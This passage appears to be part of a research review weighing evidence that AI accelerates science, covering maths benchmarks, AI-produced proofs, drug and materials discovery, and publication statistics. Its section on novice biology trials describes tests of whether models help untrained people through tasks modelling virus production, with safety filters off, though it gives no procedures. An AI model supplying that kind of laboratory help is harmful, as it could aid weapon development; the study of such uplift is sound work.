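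### Open problems on a fixed budget

Problems with known answers cannot show whether AI can find anything new. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes earlier AI solutions to unsolved problems as an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematics. Measuring how often AI can do this requires choosing the problems in advance and counting the failures.

AI solutions to unsolved problems are hard to grade because nobody has the answers. Epoch's Open Problems set therefore uses problems whose solution is an object that a program can check, such as a graph or an algorithm. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that most open problems require a general proof instead. Epoch estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems in its set have no solution of the required kind.

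FrontierMath Erdős requires proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step of a proof. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website on the problems of Paul Erdős, chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open in August 2026. He picked those he considered most difficult and interesting, and included only conjectures whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal. A system succeeds if it proves or disproves the conjecture.

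Five models each made one attempt at every conjecture, with up to \$300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%. Its solutions cost \$218 and \$247 and took about 15 hours each. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Astra also settled a third conjecture in that run, at a cost of \$405. This result did not count because Epoch had not known the model's real price and had accidentally let it overspend. The problem, which dates from 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, in which no two different selections have the same sum. Erdős believed that in any such set of $n$ numbers, the largest must be at least some fixed fraction of $2^n$. Astra showed that the largest can be as small a fraction of $2^n$ as one likes, provided the set is big enough.

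Epoch then made further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups, which *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports separately from the official score. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 conjectures, at a total cost of more than \$220,000. It produced 14 successful proofs or disproofs, but ten were for the same two conjectures. Another 172 attempts at 56 other conjectures produced nothing.

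These figures are a first check on the "scientific strip-mining" that Generous and colleagues imagined at about 30 cents an idea. Each solution cost about \$10,000 in the official run, or about \$44,000 counting all the attempts. Either price is low for a state, and for a problem that specialists have failed to solve for decades. But the successes were concentrated in a few problems, which supports the worry that repeated attempts by one model share the same blind spots. A state could not count on getting a particular result, such as a fast way to factor large numbers, by paying for more attempts.

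The scores probably understate the models' mathematical ability, because a model might find the right argument but reach its spending limit before it finishes formalising it in Lean. A proof that takes a few pages in ordinary mathematical writing can be far longer in Lean if it relies on results that nobody has yet translated. An 18-page AI proof about distances between points in the plane became 1.2 million lines of Lean.

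By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved. Many of these solutions were among the more than 700 proofs OpenAI released that month. Those solutions fell outside the fixed budget, so the 17 cannot be compared directly with Astra's two. But the results suggest that a \$300 test of public models can greatly underestimate what a developer can do a few weeks later.

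Counts of solved problems can also mislead. IO+ credited Google DeepMind with solving nine Erdős problems. That figure appears to come from a search by Tsoukalas and colleagues, whose system tried 353 formal statements and resolved nine. Adamczewski and Bloom explain that the nine statements belonged to seven problems, because some problems have several parts or versions. By their count, the search unambiguously solved four problems.

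### Novices in the laboratory

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions about troubleshooting practical laboratory problems in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Answering the questions involved no laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such knowledge helps untrained people do laboratory work.

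Researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 access to the leading language models and the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. From late June to late August 2025, both groups worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, with GPT-5 available for the last two weeks, and the developers' safety filters were off. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

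Three of the tasks formed the core sequence. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed it, a difference too small to be meaningful. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. Participants succeeded most often at growing cells, which 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group managed to do. That difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance.

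The trial was also less sensitive than Hong and colleagues had planned. They had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Biologists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is therefore weak evidence that the models made no difference.

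After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI help makes success in a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74, which would mean that AI made people less successful, to 2.62. The AI group also got further on average, and for 21 of the 22 steps tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group reached the step. These models probably gave these users a modest benefit, and a very large one is unlikely.

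The gap between the models' test scores and the novices' results has two main explanations. The first is tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire by doing or watching. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which fits this explanation. The second is that the models were often wrong and novices could not tell. Joe Torres, who co-wrote the study, told the Hindustan Times (*How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*) that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and the AI group's trust in the models fell during the eight weeks.

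*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later study of the participants' conversations with the models, supports the second explanation. It found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice and that models from 2026 gave correct advice more often. Repeating the trial today would therefore probably show a larger effect, although better advice does not guarantee better laboratory work. By November 2026, no randomised laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published, so the size of the effect for current systems is unknown.

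The benefit to novices is much clearer on computer-based tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with language models outperformed novices with only the internet, and sometimes experts. On one virology test, experts scored 22% on average and novices with AI scored 28%, the Hindustan Times reported. The latest models scored 55% to 61% on their own. The novices may have scored lower than these models partly because they used older ones, but they may also have failed to get the best answers out of the AI or ignored good ones.

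### Other sciences and expert users

The newest test in physics, described in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026), also takes place on a computer. Models choose their own experiments in a simulated world and report what they discover. Another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, judges whether each report is correct and whether the experiments support it. This is closer to real research than answering a set question, because the tested model has to decide what to investigate. But the paper warns that an AI judge may endorse unsupported findings, and simulated equipment does not break down or drift out of adjustment unless somebody programs it to.

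OpenAI has tested a more routine part of science, interpreting raw data from biology experiments. *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 of these tasks. OpenAI built the test because other benchmarks often use tidy images chosen for publication, whereas working scientists deal with failed experiments and conflicting observations. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol but that models still fall short in places. An independent test would be more persuasive, since OpenAI sells the models it is grading.

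The Molecule.one project included physical experiments, but it was a demonstration rather than a controlled test. No second team of chemists searched for a new reaction without the AI systems, and comparing only two teams would have proved little.

Trials with expert teams would be the most useful for judging national power, but they are much harder to run than trials with novices. Suppose 5% of top teams make an important breakthrough each year, and AI doubles that to 10%. A trial would need more than 400 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. No field has that many top teams to spare, and the teams without AI would have good reason to drop out. Researchers can measure smaller outcomes instead, such as how long a team takes to plan an experiment, but they then have to guess how much those outcomes matter to the field.

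### From a test score to a faster field

FrontierMath Tier 4 scores rose from about 5% to 98% in 14 months, but they don't measure how fast mathematics as a whole advances, because the tests begin after a person has found a good question and stated it precisely. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that discovering the statement of a crucial lemma, an intermediate result in a larger proof, is often much harder than proving it. Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding new conjectures and definitions at least as important as proving results, but they have no concrete proposal for testing AI on it.

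The selection of problems can also make AI seem less capable than it is. Abouzaid and colleagues used problems that several leading models had already failed to solve, and Thomas Bloom chose conjectures that had been unsolved for decades. Neither set is typical of mathematicians' daily work, and a model that fails on all of these problems might still save a researcher weeks of routine work. Once the best models solve nearly every problem in a test, as happened with Tier 4, a further jump in ability would not show up in the scores.

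The missing physical work is a bigger problem in laboratory sciences. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a September 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that scientists use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory. The biology results fit this pattern, with clear gains for novices on computer tasks and modest, uncertain ones at the bench. These results are a poor guide to how much an expert would gain, because an expert can spot bad advice that would ruin a novice's experiment but already knows much of the good advice.

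Novice trials bear more directly on whether dangerous weapons could spread to small groups, the danger that worries Fearon most. But an attacker would need more than success at laboratory tasks. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found fivefold uplift.

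Public tests mostly cover public models on small budgets, which may be their greatest limitation for judging a rivalry between states. First Proof accepted only systems built on models that anybody could use. A government with a private model could spend a thousand times Epoch's \$300 on a single problem. Its own experts could choose the questions and check the answers, and nobody outside would see the results.

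| Field | Most informative test | Models tested | Strength of controlled evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Tier 4, First Proof and FrontierMath Erdős | Mid-2025 to September 2026 | Strong for solving stated problems, absent for choosing them |
| Biology on a computer | Novices with and without AI, by Zhang and colleagues | Available by February 2026 | Moderate, for novices only |
| Biology in the laboratory | Randomised trial by Hong and colleagues | Mid-2025 | Moderate design, but few successes and old models |
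| Interpreting laboratory data | 100 routine tasks, by OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | Weak, because the developer graded its own models |
| Physics | Free exploration of a simulated world | 2026 | Weak, because an AI judged simulated work |
| Chemistry | Molecule.one project | Late 2026 | Very weak, a demonstration without a comparison group |
| Engineering and weapons | None considered here | None | None |

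## Reported discoveries and AI systems in working laboratories

The best-known results of AI in science come from outside controlled tests. Developers obtained many of them with private models and large budgets, and chose which ones to announce. To judge such a claim, it helps to ask whether the result is new, who has checked it, how much people contributed, whether somebody would have found it soon anyway, and whether it removes a bottleneck. The last two questions matter most for the balance of power, because a state gains little from a discovery that its rivals were about to make or that it cannot use.

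### The Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations, which engineers use every day, describe how liquids and gases flow. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether the equations allow a smooth flow to reach infinite speed in a finite time. This question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers \$1 million for solving each one. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an unreleased model had proved that the equations do allow it.

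OpenAI began the work on 1 September, after hearing rumours that other people had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. It had the model try all six unsolved ones and did not expect it to solve any, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). The effort grew from about 100 AI agents to as many as 10,000. After 88 hours they had a proof about a fluid that starts at rest and is then pushed by a smooth outside force. Writing the proof in Lean took another 17 hours. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) puts the computing cost of the solution at \$6 million to \$10 million, and of the whole effort at \$15 million to \$20 million.

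The result was new, but mathematicians were already close to it. Martin Hairer of EPFL in Lausanne told NPR that everyone expected this to be the next Millennium problem solved. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent nearly a year on closely related questions with help from both companies' models. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that they built on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started. OpenAI probably brought the solution forward by months rather than decades.

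How much people contributed is less clear, and outsiders have no way to settle it. Buckmaster believes that OpenAI, or its agents, had more information about his and Alpöge's approach than the company admits. The pair had kept drafts in Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the work before it became public, but says it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models.

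Most mathematicians accept the proof because the Lean code runs without errors. But in October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the code does not match the 166-page paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

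The proof has not yet removed a bottleneck in engineering. Buckmaster thinks that a deeper understanding of the equations could lead to better models of turbulence and lift, which would interest designers of aircraft or submarines. But Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that, for now, "the paper doesn't teach us much".

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and an average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If each family answers one problem, OpenAI published results on about one problem in eleven. If failed attempts took as long as successful ones, each family took the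 equivalent of about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro, counting the failures, which is still a small amount of computing for research.

Within a day of release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. The company also revised 14 others. By late November, about 42% of the main results had a proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but he thinks some of the unchecked proofs may contain serious mistakes.

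A correct result can also be unimportant. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field, and found only seven relevant, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). His sample is small and covers one field, but if the same proportion held for the whole release, about 170 manuscripts would interest specialists, which would still be a remarkable output for one model.

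Reported discoveries may also be less novel than they appear. In August, OpenAI announced ten results on problems that it said had seen no progress for at least a decade. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. OpenAI said each of the ten results cost less than \$2,000, but Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, pointed out that the company did not say how many attempts failed.

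OpenAI says nearly every October manuscript came from one prompt to one agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes Sutherland's advice to treat this as unverified until other people can use the model. Several mathematicians suspect the model also chose some of the questions, because the questions are so specific or contradict what experts believed. OpenAI did not respond when Scientific American asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model can do some of the work that the controlled tests leave to people.

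A machine-checked proof can also be correct but prove less than its announcement claims. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical basis of particle physics, "exists" in a rigorous sense, which is half of another Millennium problem. Five physicists kept the 1,147-page manuscript private for about a month while checking it. When they released the Lean code, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post hosted by Columbia University, objected that the official description of the problem explicitly excludes the weak kind of existence OpenAI had proved.

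### The Riemann hypothesis

The best-checked and most famous result is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed a pattern in the zeros of a certain function. If the pattern holds, the prime numbers stay as close as possible to their predicted distribution. Alpöge found the proof with an internal version of Claude and released it on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean code rather than as an ordinary paper.

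Lean can confirm that code proves a given statement, but somebody has to check that the statement is the right one. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers did this within a day. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof.

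Using several checkers matters because Lean itself can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug, since fixed, that let a bogus proof of the theorem pass. Such a bug is unlikely to affect several independent programs in the same way. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo also ran his own checks and found no errors.

Alpöge says he chose the approach and Claude then "far outpaced" him, supplying key steps he does not fully understand. Their collaboration lasted about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Other mathematicians are still trying to follow the argument. Rubinstein's working draft from two days after the announcement, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), explained the proof in 265 pages but still relied on 13 unproved hypotheses.

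Few people expected a proof in 2026. Tao had recently guessed that AI might help prove the hypothesis around 2050. But Alessandro Maria Masullo had already written a 900-page draft proof without AI and shared it with colleagues months earlier, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Mathematicians are still checking his draft. If it is correct, people would have solved the problem at about the same time without AI.

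On the same day, Alpöge and Buckmaster also claimed a stronger Navier–Stokes result, in which the flow breaks down without any outside force. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) notes that they had not yet released a numerical certificate that the proof depends on.

None of these proofs gives a state an obvious advantage. Mathematicians already assumed that the Riemann hypothesis was true, and a proof does not give a way to factor large numbers. A less famous result is closer to the codebreaking example. Willison reports that Anthropic spent \$100,000 on computing to search for cryptographic weaknesses with Claude, and found some. Such weaknesses do not necessarily let anyone read real messages.

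AI has made checking mathematics much faster. In August 2026, Claude agents translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, in 11 days. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* notes that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had a five-year grant for the same job. Buzzard said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, since the theorem was already known. But the result does suggest that translation into Lean will soon stop limiting how many proofs mathematicians can trust, though they will still need time to understand them.

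The race between companies may also make research more secretive. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, Tao warned that a rumour about someone's work can now set off a huge AI effort to solve the problem first, so mathematicians may stop sharing promising ideas. If researchers in other sciences did the same, governments would learn less from published work about what their rivals could do.

### An enzyme and several drugs

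In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen replied that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If that account is right, people had already done much of the work and would probably have published it soon. As in the Navier–Stokes dispute, scientists had given unfinished work to an AI system before a company announced a related result.

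In 2025, Google's AI co-scientist, a system that proposes hypotheses, took two days to suggest how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years reaching the same answer and had not yet published it. But the system had access to their 2023 paper, which contained an important part of the idea. Connecting that part to the new question was useful, but it was less than discovering the whole mechanism from scratch.

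Drugs allow a better test, because clinical trials measure whether a compound helps patients. Phase 1 trials mainly test safety, phase 2 trials test for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 trials test it in a larger group. Software contributed in different ways to the three drugs in the table.

| Drug and developer | What software did | Result in patients |
|---|---|---|
| Rentosertib, for lung scarring (Insilico Medicine) | Helped choose the protein to attack and design the molecule | In a phase 2 trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98 ml on the highest dose and fell by 20 ml on placebo over 12 weeks |
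| Zasocitinib, for psoriasis (Takeda) | Physics simulations and machine learning helped select the molecule | Two phase 3 trials met their main goals in 2025 |
| REC-994, for a disease of blood vessels in the brain (Recursion) | Image analysis matched an existing compound to the disease | Early signs of benefit did not last, and Recursion dropped the drug in 2025 |

Rentosertib is the clearest case of AI involvement from the start, but fewer than 20 patients received the highest dose, and the trial was designed mainly to test safety. The evidence for zasocitinib is much stronger, but its designers relied heavily on physics-based simulations, so it is a weaker indication of what newer AI models can do.

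In 2024, Madura Jayatunga and colleagues analyzed drugs that AI had helped discover. Of the 24 that had completed phase 1, 21 succeeded, which is better than the industry's usual rate. In phase 2, four of ten succeeded, which is about average. The samples are small, and companies may have chosen easier targets for their first attempts. Still, the pattern makes sense if AI is good at designing molecules that the body tolerates but not yet at predicting which protein causes a disease. Choosing the wrong protein is a common reason for failure in phase 2, so a company could design molecules much faster without getting many more useful drugs.

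### Predicted crystals and a robotic laboratory

Materials science has had the largest counts of claimed discoveries. The nearly 400,000 stable compounds that Generous and colleagues cite came from GNoME, a Google DeepMind system published in 2023. "Stable" here means that calculations, which usually ignore temperature, predict that a crystal will not break down into other known compounds. These calculations don't show how to make the crystal or what it would be good for.

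Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri of the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined the GNoME list in 2024 and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many of the listed compounds contained rare radioactive elements, and others were small variations on known materials. The list may still help someone looking for a material with a particular property, but its length is a poor measure of how fast materials science is moving.

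Making the compounds is slower. The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which its builders described in *Nature* in 2023, tried to automate this part. It worked in a loop:

1. Researchers chose target compounds that calculations predicted to be stable.
2. Models trained on published recipes suggested which powders to mix and how hot to make the furnace.
3. A robot weighed and mixed the powders, and a robotic arm loaded them into a furnace.
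4. After the sample cooled, another robot ground it up and moved it to an X-ray machine. Each type of crystal scatters X-rays in a characteristic pattern.
5. Software compared the pattern with the one expected for the target and estimated how much of the target the sample contained.
6. If the target made up less than half of the sample, another program used the earlier results to suggest a new recipe, and the loop began again.

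The A-Lab team reported making 41 of its 58 target materials in 17 days, during which the laboratory tested 355 recipes, or about 21 a day. Most of the successes came from recipes based on earlier papers, and the program that learned from failures accounted for only six. For most of the other 17 targets, the chemical reactions were too slow, which a faster robot would not have fixed.

Robert Palgrave of University College London, Leslie Schoop of Princeton and colleagues then re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that the A-Lab had made no new materials. They argued that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known materials. The predictions assumed that each element had its own fixed position in the crystal, but in real crystals similar elements often share positions at random, and the result may be a compound that chemists made long ago. The software did not reliably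 distinguish these disordered compounds from the predicted ordered ones. The A-Lab team acknowledged that people could analyse the data better, but replied that its aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

The dispute shows why a robotic laboratory is harder to trust than an automated proof. Lean rejects a faulty step in a proof, but software that interprets X-ray data can mistake an old material for a new one and then learn from the false result. Unless this is fixed, running such a laboratory a hundred times faster would mostly produce more wrong answers in the same time.

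Laboratories that handle liquids can run many more experiments. In the Ginkgo project, GPT-5 and the robots tested about 36,000 reaction mixtures in six rounds. The reactions were so small that hundreds fitted on one plate, and an instrument could measure the fluorescent protein by its glow. Tests of turbine alloys have no such quick signal. Unexpected failures are another problem, as the chemists in the Molecule.one project found.

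In November 2024 a doctoral student in economics at MIT released a working paper about an AI tool for materials research in a large company's laboratory. It reported that, among more than 1,000 scientists, the tool increased the number of materials discovered by 44%, patent filings by 39% and product prototypes by 17%. Leading economists praised the paper, which seemed to provide evidence the field lacked, a measured gain among professional scientists in a working laboratory. In May 2025 MIT said that it had no confidence in the data or the findings and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. The paper is therefore not evidence for or against such an effect.

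### Energy, chips and robots

In 2025, researchers at the University of Chicago used AI to look for better electrolytes, the liquids that carry charge inside a battery. They started with 58 measurements and a list of a million candidate solvents. The software suggested about ten at a time, the team built and tested batteries with them, and the results improved the next round of suggestions. After seven rounds, they had four solvents that performed about as well as the best existing ones. AI shortened only the search, not the long tests of how well a battery lasts.

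In chip design, at least one AI system has produced results that went into use. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a computer program and another program to score each version. Google reported that one of its solutions recovered 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity by scheduling jobs better. Another made a key calculation 23% faster and cut the time needed to train Gemini by 1%. AlphaEvolve also simplified an arithmetic circuit for a future Google chip, which engineers then checked. The figures are Google's own, and the gains are small but recur every day the systems run. The gains also count partly as AI research, because the same chips and calculations make AI cheaper.

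Robotics is hard to separate from AI research too, since a robot's control system is often an AI model. In an early example from 2023, Nvidia's Eureka used GPT-4 to write the rules for scoring simulated robots as they learned. Its rules beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks. A simulated robot can practise thousands of times an hour without breaking, so software can test new rules quickly. Real robots also need motors and hands that survive years of use, and Eureka does not speed up the development of those parts.

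### Single successes and sustained output

By the end of 2026, mathematics is the only one of these fields with a clear and sustained flow of substantial results. OpenAI announced major results in May, August, September and October, and Anthropic did in November. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) also reports that Meta's Muse Spark helped mathematicians write six papers that solved five open problems, using an ordinary chat window. Results from three companies are unlikely to be luck. The number of results is less certain, because more than half of the main results in OpenAI's October release had still not been machine-checked in late November.

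Drug discovery has a steady supply of new candidates, but so far only a few have proved effective in patients. Chip and software optimisation may be producing small gains all the time, mostly inside companies that publish only the best ones. Materials research has produced hundreds of thousands of predictions but very few new substances that anyone uses. Energy research has one real success, the electrolytes, and robotics has promising results in simulation.

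AI systems produce results most steadily in fields where a computer can check answers quickly. Codebreaking is one of those fields, and a government getting results there at a similar rate would be unlikely to publish them.

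## Statistics on papers, patents, products and productivity

Announced discoveries are a small, hand-picked part of what researchers produce. Public statistics cover ordinary work too, and most go back decades, so they can show whether research has sped up since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. New research shows up in some of these statistics within days and in others only much later. A physicist can post a paper the day she finishes it, but a new drug usually takes more than ten years to reach patients, and any effect on the economy comes later still.

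### Papers and preprints

Physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post preprints, papers not yet peer reviewed, on a free website called arXiv. It received 9,869 papers in September 2016 and 20,569 in September 2024, according to the Russian news outlet The Insider (2026). That is growth of just under 10% a year. RMF24's *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?* (2026) reports 26,646 for September 2025, up 30% in a year, and 40,363 for September 2026, up another 51%. If growth had continued at the 2016–2024 rate, arXiv would have received about 24,700 papers in September 2026.

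This is a very clear break in the trend, but much of the increase is probably text that took little effort to produce. arXiv says AI tools have removed the practical limit on how many papers one person can prepare. According to Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council and is quoted in The Insider, a fairly small share of authors send in many poor papers. Gault (2026) reported for 404 Media that moderators are struggling to keep up. Since 1 October, arXiv has allowed each author only two submissions a month, but Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) put October's total at 42,000. A paper counts only against the limit of the person who uploads it, so a research group can divide the uploads among its members.

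Some of the growth also comes from more people working on AI. The Insider reports that arXiv's artificial intelligence section grew more than sixfold in two years, while its other sections doubled. But the total also only doubled, so the other sections must have slightly less than doubled, unless the figures count some papers in more than one section.

Simple counting mistakes can also look like an acceleration. *Looks Like it is Happening…* (2026), by the mathematician Peter Woit, reported 73% more papers in theoretical particle physics in January 2026 than in January 2025. A reader pointed out that his search had probably used the date of each paper's latest revision. This inflates the count for recent months because it adds older papers revised in those months, while papers first submitted then have not yet been revised and moved to later months. The increase was 13% when counted by original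 submission date.

Journals report growth as well. Springer Nature's submissions rose by more than 30% to 3.1 million, and it published 539,000 research articles (Research Information, *Springer Nature reports growth in submissions, usage and OA publishing*). Submissions to MDPI, a large open-access publisher, rose 12% in 2025 to more than 669,000 (Research Information, *MDPI reports 12 per cent rise in submissions in 2025 annual results*). Published articles are a slightly better measure than submissions because editors have rejected some of the bad submissions, but open-access publishers usually charge authors for each article, which gives them a reason to accept more. Free repositories have no such incentive, and one that hosts engineering preprints, engrXiv, began declining roughly half of its submissions after an influx of papers that only sounded technical (engrXiv, 2025).

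A count of papers can overstate progress even when the papers are correct, because a paper that nobody understands does little to help other researchers. RMF24 reports that Kevin Buzzard now needs AI tools to pick out the valuable papers from each day's new ones, and that he finds AI sometimes explains its results very badly.

### What happens to scientists who use AI

Several studies have tried to measure how much more individual scientists produce with AI. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (*Science*, 2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues used 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023, recorded how its choice of words differed from people's, and used a program to look for the same pattern in newer abstracts. They counted an author as a user of language models from the first paper with clear signs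 of one. They then compared each user's output before and after that date with the output of similar authors who showed no such signs.

After adopting AI, authors posted 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv, the main repository for biology, and 60% more on SSRN, which covers social science and law. Authors with Asian names at Asian institutions had the largest increases, up to 89%, compared with 24% to 46% for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. The difference suggests that much of the benefit came from help with writing in English, which saves scientists time but does not speed up experiments.

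The increase may be partly an artefact. The adoption date is always a month in which the author posted a paper, and people who are about to write a lot have more reason to try a writing tool. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not claim that AI caused the whole rise. Their data end before models could carry out long research tasks. Even if every arXiv author had become 36% more productive, that would not explain a total 63% above the old trend in September 2026. Probably newer models have had a bigger effect, more people have started posting papers, or both.

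The same study found that in papers without signs of AI use, more complex prose went with a better chance of publication in a journal or conference, while in papers with such signs it went with a worse chance. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal. Editors can no longer treat polished prose as a sign of careful work, though these results do not prove that papers written with AI are weaker on average.

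Liang, Manning and Zou (2025) used a related method to estimate how common AI-written text was in 1.1 million papers from January 2020 to September 2024. They found signs of AI writing in up to 22% of text in computer science, but no more than 9% in mathematics and in the Nature journals. At that time arXiv was still receiving about 20,600 papers a month, so most of its growth came after AI writing was common in at least one field.

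The largest study covering both older and newer kinds of AI is *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which *Nature* accepted. It covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. A language model trained to recognise AI methods from titles and abstracts found 310,957 papers (0.75%) that used them. Scientists who had used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who had not, received almost five times as many citations, and began leading projects 1.4 years earlier.

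The threefold difference may overstate how much AI speeds up research, because prolific scientists have more chances to write at least one AI paper. If chance alone decided which 0.75% of papers used AI, a scientist with 30 papers would be about 27 times as likely to have written one as a scientist with a single paper. Hao and colleagues reduced this bias by comparing scientists with similar early careers, and the advantage remained. But ambitious scientists may still be more likely to take up new methods, and Hao and colleagues say they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

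### Citations, topics and novelty

The same study found that papers that used AI cover a narrower range of subjects. Hao and colleagues represented each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, in which papers on similar subjects lie close together, and measured how far random batches of papers spread. Batches of AI papers spread 4.6% less than batches of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper also cited one another 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper, which suggests that many groups were working on one popular problem without building on each other's results. The narrowing seems to come from a preference for subjects with plenty of data.

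A 4.6% difference is small, and some of it may come from the words AI papers share, such as "neural network", rather than from their subjects. AI papers may also add to other work rather than replace it, so science as a whole may not have narrowed. But if the preference for data-rich subjects persists, AI will speed up some fields much more than others, and developing a new kind of weapon with no existing test data would be among the work it speeds up less.

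Other results are more favourable to AI. Kusumegi and colleagues found that authors who adopted language models were 12% more likely to cite books, and that they cited newer and slightly less famous work. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) associates AI use with more novelty and more citations, in both the short and the long term, though the size of the benefit depends on how researchers use it. Papers that adapt AI closely to a field's problems do especially well on some measures. These results can all be true, because a scientist can read more widely and write a more original paper while the field as a whole concentrates on the same large datasets.

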